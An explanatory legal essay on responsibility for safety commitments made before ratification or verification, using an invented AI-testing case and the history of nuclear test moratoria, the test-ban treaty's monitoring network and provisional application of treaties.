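# Responsibility for safety commitments made before their ratification or verification

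## What signature, ratification, verification and enforcement each add

An interim commitment is a safety promise that a state or company makes before it is ratified, verified or enforceable. Such promises are common. Governments sign arms control treaties years before their parliaments approve them, and companies publish safety pledges that no outside body checks. International law has some rules for this interim period, mainly in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, apply and end treaties. Those rules apply only to states and require much less of a signatory than the signed treaty would.

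In an invented case, a state called Arden signs a treaty requiring governments to make AI developers test powerful models before release. On the same day, Lumen, a developer based in Arden, signs a public pledge to test its own models in the same way. Arden's parliament has not yet voted on the treaty when Lumen releases a model without testing it. Criminals then use the model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring state, Brook.

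Someone who asks who is responsible for this may be asking about duty, answerability or liability. Duty concerns who had to make sure that the test took place. Answerability is the duty to explain oneself to a body that can judge the explanation. Liability is the legal duty to repair the damage or pay for it. A party can easily have one of these without another. Lumen took on a duty by its own words and may still answer to nobody for it. Arden's technology minister may have to explain the disaster to parliament without owing the hospitals anything.

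The promises were also incomplete in three ways. Arden had signed but not ratified, so it had not consented to be bound. Nobody outside Lumen checked whether the company ran the test, and neither document included a sanction for skipping it. Fixing one of these gaps does little to fix the others. Ratification would have committed Arden to requiring tests, but it would not have provided an inspector to check that Lumen ran them. An inspector could have discovered the missing test without having the power to fine anyone.

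| Step | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | An agreed text and, where ratification is to follow, a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose | The signatory need not yet carry out the treaty's terms |
| Ratification | The state's consent to be bound | Performance waits until the treaty enters into force |
| Entry into force | A duty to perform the treaty in good faith | Outside checks exist only if the treaty provides for them |
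| Verification | Evidence of compliance from someone other than the promisor | Proof of a breach carries no automatic penalty |
| Enforcement | Compulsion, or a cost for the party in breach | The people harmed may still receive nothing |

The order of signature, ratification and verification can vary. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention, a signature binds a state immediately if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agreed to it. If they chose ratification instead, the treaty enters into force under its own terms or, if it has none on this point, once every negotiating state has consented. A state can therefore ratify a treaty and wait years for the others.

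### What a signatory owes under Article 18

Article 18 of the convention governs that wait. It obliges a state "to refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty", which lawyers call the interim obligation. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, stresses that this does not require a state to comply with the substantive provisions of the pending treaty, so Arden need not order any tests. Arden need not ratify the treaty either. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, rejected a proposal to oblige signatories even to submit a treaty for ratification (Dörr, 2018, *Article 18*, a chapter of a commentary on the convention). Rydberg treats the interim obligation as customary international law, which also binds states that are not party to the convention. The United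 States, for example, signed the convention but never ratified it.

Under clause (a), the obligation begins when a state signs a treaty subject to ratification or exchanges the documents that make one up. The Commission's final draft, which Dörr quotes, would have imposed the duty earlier, on states that had merely agreed to negotiate, for as long as the talks went on. The adopted text omits that clause, so a state has no such duty while it is only negotiating.

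Clause (a) ends the obligation once the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party". The article prescribes no form for this, and practice varies. In May 2002 the United States sent a formal letter about the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The letter told the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary (official keeper), that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". Sudan sent a nearly identical letter about the same treaty in 2008, as did the Trump administration about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. Ronald Reagan was less formal in 1987, when he told the Senate in a message that he would not submit the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions for its approval.

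Rydberg, who collects these examples, argues that a withdrawal needs some formality and publicity, because the signature had both. She considers notice to the depositary the best method. At the Vienna conference that adopted the convention, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way for a state to show that it would not join was to defeat the treaty's purpose. Critics called this unworkable because it would have left Article 18 with nothing to forbid. The formality that Rydberg recommends is easy to meet, since Article 18 imposes no notice period, payment or duty to give reasons.

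Clause (b) covers a state that has gone beyond signing and consented to be bound, usually by ratifying, before the treaty enters into force. Its duty lasts only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Nobody has settled how long that is. Argentina, Ecuador and Uruguay proposed a limit of 12 months, and Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the Commission on treaty law, proposed ten years; Dörr lists both as failed proposals. Only clause (b) has this condition. Read literally, the rule is therefore oddly stricter on a state that has only signed, which remains under the duty however long entry into force takes, until it announces that it will not join. A state that has ratified can argue that the delay has released it.

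States have sometimes withdrawn their consent after ratifying a treaty. *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (Gragl and Fitzmaurice, 2019) cites Malaysia, which withdrew its ratification of the Rome Statute in early May 2019, a few weeks before the statute would have entered into force for it.

### When an act defeats a treaty

What Article 18 requires depends largely on the word "defeat", which the convention neither defines nor uses elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Gragl and Fitzmaurice count the article among the convention's most opaque provisions. They add that the legal consequences of a breach are just as unclear.

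On the oldest reading, a state defeats a treaty by making its later performance pointless. Hersch Lauterpacht, an earlier rapporteur of the Commission, imagined a state that promises to cede territory and then, before ratification, disposes of all the public property that would have passed with the land. A group of Harvard scholars had offered a similar case in 1935, in which the state gives part of the promised territory to someone else. In both examples, the other side ratifies a treaty that can no longer give it what it was promised.

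A state that acts against a safety treaty before it enters into force rarely makes the treaty pointless. In *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force*, a 2001 law review article, Klabbers imagines a state that signs a disarmament convention and goes on buying the weapons the convention will ban. If anything, the purchases show how badly the world needs the convention, and Klabbers sees a paradox in the fact that worse conduct strengthens the case for the treaty. He concludes that, on an ordinary reading of Article 18, this state breaks no law. Angola did something similar when it signed the convention against landmines and went on using them, which drew heavy criticism.

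Gragl and Fitzmaurice reject confining the article to bargains between two states because this would contradict the drafters' intentions. Klabbers instead proposes a test of "manifest intent", under which a breach depends on the intention that a state's conduct makes plain. He finds two other tests inadequate, the accused state's actual intention and the injured state's legitimate expectations. His test does not require a court to determine what a government actually intended, and it fits treaties that lay down general norms. Klabbers concedes that the test is abstract and that there is little state practice or case law to clarify it.

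Jonas and Saunders argue in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty* that the rule against defeating a treaty between signature and ratification preserves the situation as it stood at signature, so that legislatures can review the treaty. On that reading, a state that starts a new weapons programme after signing would be more likely to breach the rule than one that continues as before. Rydberg sets a high threshold for a breach, but thinks the provisions that negotiators select for early application help show what would meet it. The landmine convention, for instance, allows states to apply its central ban before the convention enters into force for them. In her view, breaching such a core provision may defeat the treaty, but does not necessarily do so.

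*Opel Austria* is the closest a court has come to applying any of this. Austria had subsidised a General Motors gearbox plant in Vienna, and the European Community thought the aid distorted trade. On 13 December 1993 the Community became the last party to deposit its approval of the Agreement on the European Economic Area, which prohibited customs duties between the parties, including Austria. A week later the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a 4.9% duty on the gearboxes. The agreement entered into force on 1 January 1994. The regulation imposing the duty appeared in an issue of the Community's official journal that was dated 31 December but came out on 11 January.

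The company sued, and the Court of First Instance annulled the duty in *Opel Austria GmbH v Council of the European Union* (1997). The court treated Article 18 as codifying a customary principle of good faith that also bound the Community, and linked that principle to the protection of legitimate expectations in Community law. Once the Community had deposited its approval and the date of entry into force was known, businesses could challenge any new measure that contradicted provisions due to have direct effect on them. The court also found that the backdated journal and the conflict between two sets of rules violated legal certainty.

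The tests give different answers on these facts. A duty on one type of gearbox from one factory did not make a free-trade agreement among more than a dozen states pointless, so there was no breach under the oldest reading. Whether there was manifest intent is arguable. The timing and the backdating seem to count against the Council, but it blamed the backlog of legislation that needs publishing at the end of every year and maintained that an earlier free-trade agreement with Austria entitled it to impose the duty. The case was decided on legitimate expectations, which Opel could rely on only because Community law gave a private company access to a court with the power to annul the measure. Rydberg calls the judgment perhaps the most relevant one on Article 18, but reports that no court or tribunal has ever held that the article itself was violated.

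The American letter of 6 May 2002 ended the obligation, so it could hardly have breached it. Rydberg argues that the United States had already breached it through agreements in which it sought promises from other governments not to surrender Americans to the court. Because the court cannot try people in their absence, she argues, these agreements thwarted its main tasks. Only conduct before the letter could count as a breach, but she does not say when this conduct took place, and the documents she cites on the agreements come from 2003 and 2005.

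Even with the right dates, the tests would disagree, because the court could still try nationals of other countries and so the statute was not pointless. The manifest intent test fits better but has its own problem. The clearest evidence that a state means to undermine a treaty is a public statement rejecting it, but under clause (a) that statement also releases the state from its obligation. A government is therefore exposed to a claim if it acts before announcing its rejection, but may lawfully do the same thing afterwards.

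Arden would probably escape responsibility on every reading. Tolerating one untested release did not prevent the treaty from working later, and Arden's inaction left things as they were at signature. The case against Arden would be stronger if it had waived an existing test so that Lumen could release the model before the parliamentary vote.

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a treaty, or parts of it, provisionally before it enters into force. The provisions they apply then bind them, and a state that breaches those provisions is internationally responsible. A state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

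### When a state answers for a company

The argument so far has concerned Arden's conduct, but Lumen released the model. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out when a private act counts as an act of the state. They are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries, police and courts. It is also responsible for a private body that exercises governmental authority under a law, so if Arden had authorised a private laboratory to certify models, a false certificate could count as Arden's act. The same applies to people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and to private conduct that the state later adopts as its own.

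An ordinary commercial release fits none of these categories, and the threshold for control is high. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but declined to treat their abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. A subsidy to Lumen, or a large government contract with it, would fall well short of that standard.

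A state can also be at fault for what it failed to prevent. Under the duty of due diligence, which exists even without a treaty, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from activities that it controls or knows about on its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, but did not find that Albania had laid them.

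A treaty can make a state's duty to prevent harm more definite. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's own act, but that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it. The standard in such cases is effort, so a state that did what it reasonably could is not at fault merely because the harm occurred.

Due diligence is therefore a more serious matter for Arden than Article 18. Brook would have to show that Arden knew or should have known of the danger and had the means to act. The unratified treaty would help Brook as evidence that Arden recognised the risk of untested models when it signed. How far the duty extends to harm done through software, as opposed to mines, smoke or armed groups, is unsettled. Even if Brook won, it might receive compensation late or not at all. Albania settled the *Corfu Channel*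 award only in the 1990s, and Serbia did not have to pay any compensation.

### Why a company's pledge is not a treaty

None of these treaty rules apply to Lumen's pledge. Article 1 of the Vienna Convention limits the convention to treaties between states, and Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements that states make with "other subjects of international law", which include international organisations. It does not turn a company's public statement into an international agreement, even when a government drafts the text and hosts the signing. So Lumen has no interim obligation and could drop its pledge the next day without notifying anyone.

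The pledge may also have legal effect under domestic law in other ways. If Lumen repeated the promise in a contract with a customer or a government department, that party could sue on it. Consumer-protection law may treat the promise as deceptive if Lumen advertised a practice that it did not follow. Securities law can similarly apply if a false statement misled investors. In a negligence claim, the hospitals could cite the pledge as evidence that Lumen knew what a careful developer would do. Each of these claims has conditions that a vague promise may fail to meet. "We aim to test our most capable models" is harder for a court to apply than a promise that names a test and a date.

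These routes may still make the company's promise easier to enforce than Arden's, even though it is weaker on paper. A domestic court has jurisdiction over a company whether or not the company agrees, and it can order payment and seize assets. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction.

One can see these differences in any interim commitment, whether by a nuclear power or a software company, by asking who had to act, who checked, what happened on breach, and who bore the loss. In the invented case, Lumen had to run the test because it had said it would, and Arden had to take reasonable care because general international law required it, regardless of the signed treaty. Nobody checked whether they did. On breach, Lumen faced whatever claim a domestic court would accept, while Arden faced a possible claim from Brook and a probable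 dispute over whether any court could hear it. The hospitals and their patients bore the loss until one of those claims succeeded.

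## Nuclear test bans without verification or entry into force

From November 1958 to August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons, although no treaty forbade such explosions and no inspectors checked for them. Each government had announced its own halt. Whether any of them broke this moratorium depends largely on the conditions each attached to its announcement, and on whether a public announcement can bind a state.

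### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet legislature decreed an end to Soviet tests, but left the government free to resume if other powers kept testing. The timing suited Moscow because, as Richards and Zavales (1996) note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet Union had finished a very large series nine days earlier and the United States was a few weeks from starting one. President Eisenhower dismissed the decree as a gimmick, and the American series went ahead. Western governments replied that unilateral declarations were worthless without inspection, as Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies, recalled in *Statement by the Prime Minister*.

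That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect secret tests. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which would identify about 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT) or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, but the scientists did not settle who could send them. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, whereas the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

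On 22 August, the day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (Eisenhower, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He would extend the halt year by year only if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a year was exactly the time needed to prepare the next series of tests. He also counted more than thirty American explosions in the Pacific since late April. He declared that these and the British tests released the Soviet Union from the obligation it had "unilaterally assumed". His answers reached other governments through the Soviet mission to the UN, attached to Arkadev's *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958).

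All three powers then tested heavily until the negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October. The United States and Britain stopped that day, but the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this freed the United States from "any obligation" under its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well. By the time the moratorium took hold, both superpowers had publicly declared themselves released from their promises.

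In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension of nuclear tests to the end of the year and Britain did the same, as Time reported. The Soviet government went further, resolving not to test unless the Western powers did. It said that only a Western resumption would free it "of this pledge", in the translation that a New Zealand newspaper printed (The Press, *Atom Tests*, 1959). But on 29 December, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American suspension would expire in two days. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing and promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

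### The dispute over underground tests

The negotiators never turned these statements into a treaty, partly because they could not agree on what seismometers could detect. The Geneva scientists had worked with data from a single contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the new Hardtack II tests in Nevada showed explosions were harder to identify than the scientists had thought. The proposed network would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons, and keeping the old threshold would take far more stations. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was approximately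 zero.

Matters got worse when Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, which might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. This technique is called decoupling. An advisory panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. They also refused to consider the Hardtack data, arguing that the seismometers differed from the models specified in 1958. Their criticism of the calibration was stronger, since fewer than thirty of the recording stations could measure magnitude properly. Berkner's panel also warned, in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, that the estimates had "all the limitations of that small sample".

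In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only the tests it thought it could police, which included underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. It asked for an inspection quota that would have meant about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the threshold in March but offered no inspection quota. It also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests, which would have put an unverified promise alongside the verified treaty. American experts equated magnitude 4.75 with about 20 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet site, so the threshold would have restricted the Soviet Union much more tightly than the United States.

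Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than that standard if anyone had built it. American officials in 1959 could hardly have known this from three usable explosions, but the governments still gave up a comprehensive ban partly because of a technical estimate that turned out to be badly wrong. Better seismology could not have settled how much undetected cheating a government will tolerate. Richards and Zavales point out that this is a political question, but the negotiators kept asking technical experts to answer it.

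### Experiments that Eisenhower did not count as tests

None of the moratorium statements defined a test. This became a practical problem in June 1959, when designers at the Los Alamos laboratory found that several weapons in the stockpile or about to enter it might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at one point. To find out, the laboratory proposed hydronuclear experiments, in which high explosive compresses much too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion in the usual sense, though the experiments can still release a little fission energy.

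Eisenhower approved the plan for hydronuclear experiments. In a message dated 31 December 1959, Washington told Los Alamos that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) counts 35 at Los Alamos from January 1960 onwards, and a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Officials prepared an announcement in case they needed one, but almost no one outside the laboratory noticed the programme for more than a decade.

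The experiments had a good purpose, and their results led the laboratory to modify a weapon that was later involved in a bomber crash at Palomares in Spain. The explosive in one of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the modification had cut the risk of a sizeable nuclear blast in such an accident more than a thousandfold. They worked at the laboratory whose programme they were defending, and the details remain classified, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

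The ruling is harder to defend, because the government that made the promise also decided, in secret, what the promise covered. The timing helps the American case, since the first experiment took place twelve days after the formal suspension expired. If it was a test, the United States broke only its promise to give notice. Even that is debatable, because Eisenhower had said publicly that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue.

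### France tests and the Soviet Union resumes

France had not promised to stop testing and took no part in the Geneva negotiations. Despite recommendations from the UN General Assembly, it exploded its first bomb, with a yield of 60 to 70 kilotons, in Algeria on 13 February 1960 and carried out three more tests there by April 1961. Moscow could therefore argue that a Western power was still testing while the Soviet Union was not. Moscow Radio later claimed that the United States had collected nuclear information from France during the moratorium, according to *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*, an October 1961 news report on Papers Past.

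The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first device on 1 September. It blamed Western threats over Berlin, and Khrushchev said his government had acted "with an aching heart", according to Realtime1960s' news digest *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. American intelligence agencies thought Berlin was a factor but also found technical motives, chiefly the development of missile defences, according to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). They could not rule out that the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the moratorium. A fuller CIA estimate (1961) considered what the new tests might include if it had.

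President Kennedy responded on 5 September with his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), which left open for four more days an offer to ban all tests that produced fallout. Khrushchev rejected the offer. American officials had themselves been considering resuming tests. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of archived documents, includes two memoranda about a possible American announcement, written one and two weeks before the Soviet announcement.

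In a speech on 2 March 1962, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of "callously" breaking its moratorium with more than 40 tests in two months, after preparing them secretly for many months while its diplomats negotiated. He did not think the series had given Moscow nuclear superiority, but he feared another might. The United States had fallen behind in readiness. Los Alamos had lost much of its testing expertise to other work within a year of stopping tests, and Kennedy argued that no free society could keep its best scientists waiting for another country to break an agreement. He ordered atmospheric tests from late April and promised never again to offer an uninspected moratorium.

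The Soviet Union gained data by resuming tests but lost some standing among countries outside both blocs. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, reminded Washington in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)* (1961) that India had written in July 1961 that any state that resumed testing would be "primarily responsible" for the damage. Nobody could penalize the Soviet Union on the strength of that opinion. Both superpowers also failed to get the comprehensive ban that their leaders apparently wanted. Their 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Kennedy acknowledged that fallout from his own test series might damage people's health, but none of the governments' statements had given those people any claim for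 the harm.

### When a public promise binds a state

Kennedy's accusation was political. Legally, the Soviet Union could have breached its pledge only if governments can bind themselves through public statements, without a treaty. In two 1974 cases about French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, the International Court of Justice held that they can.

Australia and New Zealand sued France in May 1973, asking the International Court of Justice to stop atmospheric nuclear tests that were spreading fallout. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. It continued testing in 1973 and 1974, despite an interim order from the Court to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries' territory. During 1974, however, the French president, foreign minister and defence minister stated that the atmospheric tests would end that year. They said this in a presidential communiqué,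 a letter to New Zealand's prime minister, press conferences, a television interview and a speech to the UN General Assembly.

In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice said it was well recognised that unilateral declarations may create legal obligations. A declaration binds a state if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound by its terms. The declaration can be spoken or written, and nobody has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The Court based this on good faith, since other governments may trust such a declaration and are entitled to have the state honour it.

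Intention is the difficult condition, because governments often announce plans without meaning to give up the right to change them. The Court accepted that not every unilateral act creates an obligation, and it said that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read restrictively. It found the necessary intention in the words of the French statements and the circumstances in which the ministers made them. France had addressed the whole world and must have expected other governments to rely on what it said. The Court gave particular weight to the president, whose public statements as head of state were acts of France.

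One objection is that the Court treated France's statements as a commitment when the people they were supposed to protect did not. Australia's attorney-general had publicly said that the French foreign minister's words fell far short of an undertaking. The Court decided by nine votes to six that France's promise had given the applicants what they wanted, so there was nothing left to decide. Four of the dissenting judges, including Humphrey Waldock, argued that the applicants had also asked for a ruling that the tests were unlawful. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the two judgments, suggests that the Court was avoiding that question because nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them.

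The promise was also limited to atmospheric tests. When France announced a series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand returned to the Court, which had allowed for this if anything affected the basis of its judgment. The Court rejected the request because the judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. France carried out six more underground tests without breaking its promise.

The Soviet pledge of August 1959 meets these conditions quite well. The government made it publicly, called it a pledge and named the one event that would release it. The vocabulary is also evidence of intention, since both Khrushchev and Eisenhower had described their earlier declarations as obligations from which the other side's tests released them. The dispute over Berlin did not release the Soviet Union from the pledge. The French tests are a better defence, because the pledge referred to "the Western Powers"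 in general, and a restrictive reading would favour Moscow. But the Soviet Union was negotiating with the United States and Britain, and neither had resumed testing. It had also waited more than eighteen months after the first French explosion before resuming its own tests. On balance, it seems more likely than not that the Soviet Union breached its pledge, but no court had jurisdiction to decide the question. The United States had a much easier promise to keep. It had reserved its freedom to test, and Kennedy announced the resumption ten days before the first American explosion.

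### A treaty that needs 44 ratifications

In the 1990s, governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference could adopt the text only if every member agreed. India did not, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996. The treaty enters into force 180 days after ratification by 44 named states that took part in the conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to keep any country with nuclear technology from staying outside the treaty, but it allows any one of the 44 to stop the treaty from entering into force.

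The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 specified states have ratified it, and nine of them have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it is not one of the 44, so the treaty still needs nine ratifications.

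The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favor, 51 against and 67 needed for approval. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test to keep its own stockpile reliable. Both arguments go back to the moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt had based the second on Los Alamos's experience, warning that a country dependent on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" when it cannot test. The vote did not cancel the American signature, and the Clinton administration assured other governments that it would continue to act as a signatory.

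Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 had a similar effect. President Putin presented it as matching the American position, and Russia kept its signature and its monitoring stations. Russia and the United States therefore both remain under the interim obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose. That obligation is unusually clear because in 2016 the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including Russia, China and the United States, jointly declared that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

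### What the monitoring network can detect

In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the verification system. The commission runs the International Monitoring System and sends its data to member states. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Altun and Oran (2026) in *Türkiye, nükleer deneme karşıtı anlaşmanın güçlü destekçilerinden biri* that there were 307 monitoring stations. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, and others detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The design includes 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the network discussed in Geneva in 1960. Fifty of them determine what the network detects because they send data continuously. The other 120 supply data on request.

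Richards and Zavales give a global detection threshold of about magnitude 3 to 3.5. For the Nevada site they cite the relation m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, so magnitude 3.5 corresponds to roughly 0.3 kilotons. The relation for the former Soviet site in Kazakhstan gives about 0.05 kilotons, because the rock there transmits the signal better. These figures assume that the bomb is packed tightly into the rock. If a cavity reduced the apparent yield tenfold, as Berkner's panel expected, a 3-kiloton explosion in Nevada could look like one of 0.3 kilotons. In 2006 the network recorded North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton, even though many of the stations did not yet exist.

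A tremor alone does not prove that a government tested a nuclear weapon. Radioactive gas can prove it, but a deep and well-sealed explosion may release none. The treaty therefore provides for on-site inspections, in which a team searches an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A member state can request one, and at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council must approve it. That council will exist only once the treaty is in force. Until then, the Preparatory Commission can train inspectors and hold exercises, but it cannot require any state to admit them. It also does not rule on compliance, so each government draws its own conclusions from the data.

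### Accusations that the network cannot settle

Countries have conducted fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 before. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty, so none broke a commitment under it. In *30 years later* (2026), an article for IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, Xanthe Hall maintains that every signatory complies, which the US government disputes.

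The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear explosion" without defining one. The United States reads this as a zero-yield standard, which rules out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Some of the Los Alamos experiments that Eisenhower approved would not meet this standard. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing it, and the State Department has since raised concerns about China. Both countries say they observe a testing moratorium. An experiment with a yield equivalent to a few pounds of TNT leaves no seismic signal that a distant station could find, so the treaty's monitoring network cannot confirm or refute such accusations.

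At the end of October 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and announced that, on his orders, the Pentagon would begin nuclear weapons tests of its own "on an equal basis". He did not explain whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said the plan did not involve underground nuclear tests, according to the Russian Mail.ru news item *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*. The Kremlin denied that Russia or China was testing and promised to match any American test. In mid-November, Russia's ambassador complained that Washington had still not officially explained its position.

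The American accusations became more specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to conceal its activities. China rejected the charge. Floyd replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. DiNanno and Floyd could both be right if the explosion was small or well hidden. An inspection in 2020 might have settled the matter, but nobody had the authority to order one.

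Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Like the similar Soviet pledge of 1959, this one is weak because each government decides for itself whether the other has tested. A monitoring network would make it easy to disprove a false claim of a large explosion, but a claim of a very small one would be much harder to disprove.

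The two governments had already judged each other's compliance in this way under SALT II, which limited their long-range missiles and bombers. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, yet announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and could take complaints to a joint commission from an earlier agreement, but the commission could not rule on them. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of deploying a prohibited new missile, the SS-25, and of encoding the flight data that the Americans needed to check its missile tests. Moscow replied that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of an older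 missile. In May 1986 Reagan decided that Soviet violations had released the United States from the treaty's limits, and that November the US Air Force exceeded them by putting one more bomber carrying cruise missiles into service.

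## Treaties applied provisionally: the Energy Charter and Syria's chemical weapons

Provisional application commits a state to much more than a moratorium or a bare signature does, because the state must carry out the treaty's terms before it enters into force. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, yet it owes more than $65 billion under that treaty to the former shareholders of an oil company. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013, and foreign inspectors entered the country within weeks, although the government hid part of its weapons programme from them.

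### The rules on provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention covers provisional application in a few lines. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) adds detail in twelve guidelines and a commentary. The Guide is not binding. Most of it describes existing law, though the Commission acknowledges that some parts are closer to recommendations. In the UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* (2021), adopted without a vote, governments welcomed the Guide and underlined that no state has to apply a treaty provisionally.

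A state can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in several ways. The treaty may require provisional application of every signatory, or let each state opt in or out, as the Arms Trade Treaty does. States can also conclude a separate treaty for the purpose, or agree through a resolution of an international organisation or conference. In exceptional cases, one state may declare that it will provisionally apply a treaty that has no clause on the subject. The other states must then accept the declaration expressly, preferably in writing, and not merely fail to object.

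The Commission presumes that provisional application creates a binding obligation unless states agree to give it a weaker effect. A state that breaches the obligation is responsible under the same general rules as for any other treaty, and must repair the damage. The Guide creates no court to hear the claim, so an injured party still needs a tribunal whose jurisdiction the state has accepted, perhaps in the treaty itself.

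Under the Commission's rules, a government that has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach. It can dispute its consent only if it gave that consent in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may consent. However, states can agree to include limits from domestic law in the agreement itself. Some free-trade agreements, for example, apply provisionally to a country only if its "constitutional requirements permit".

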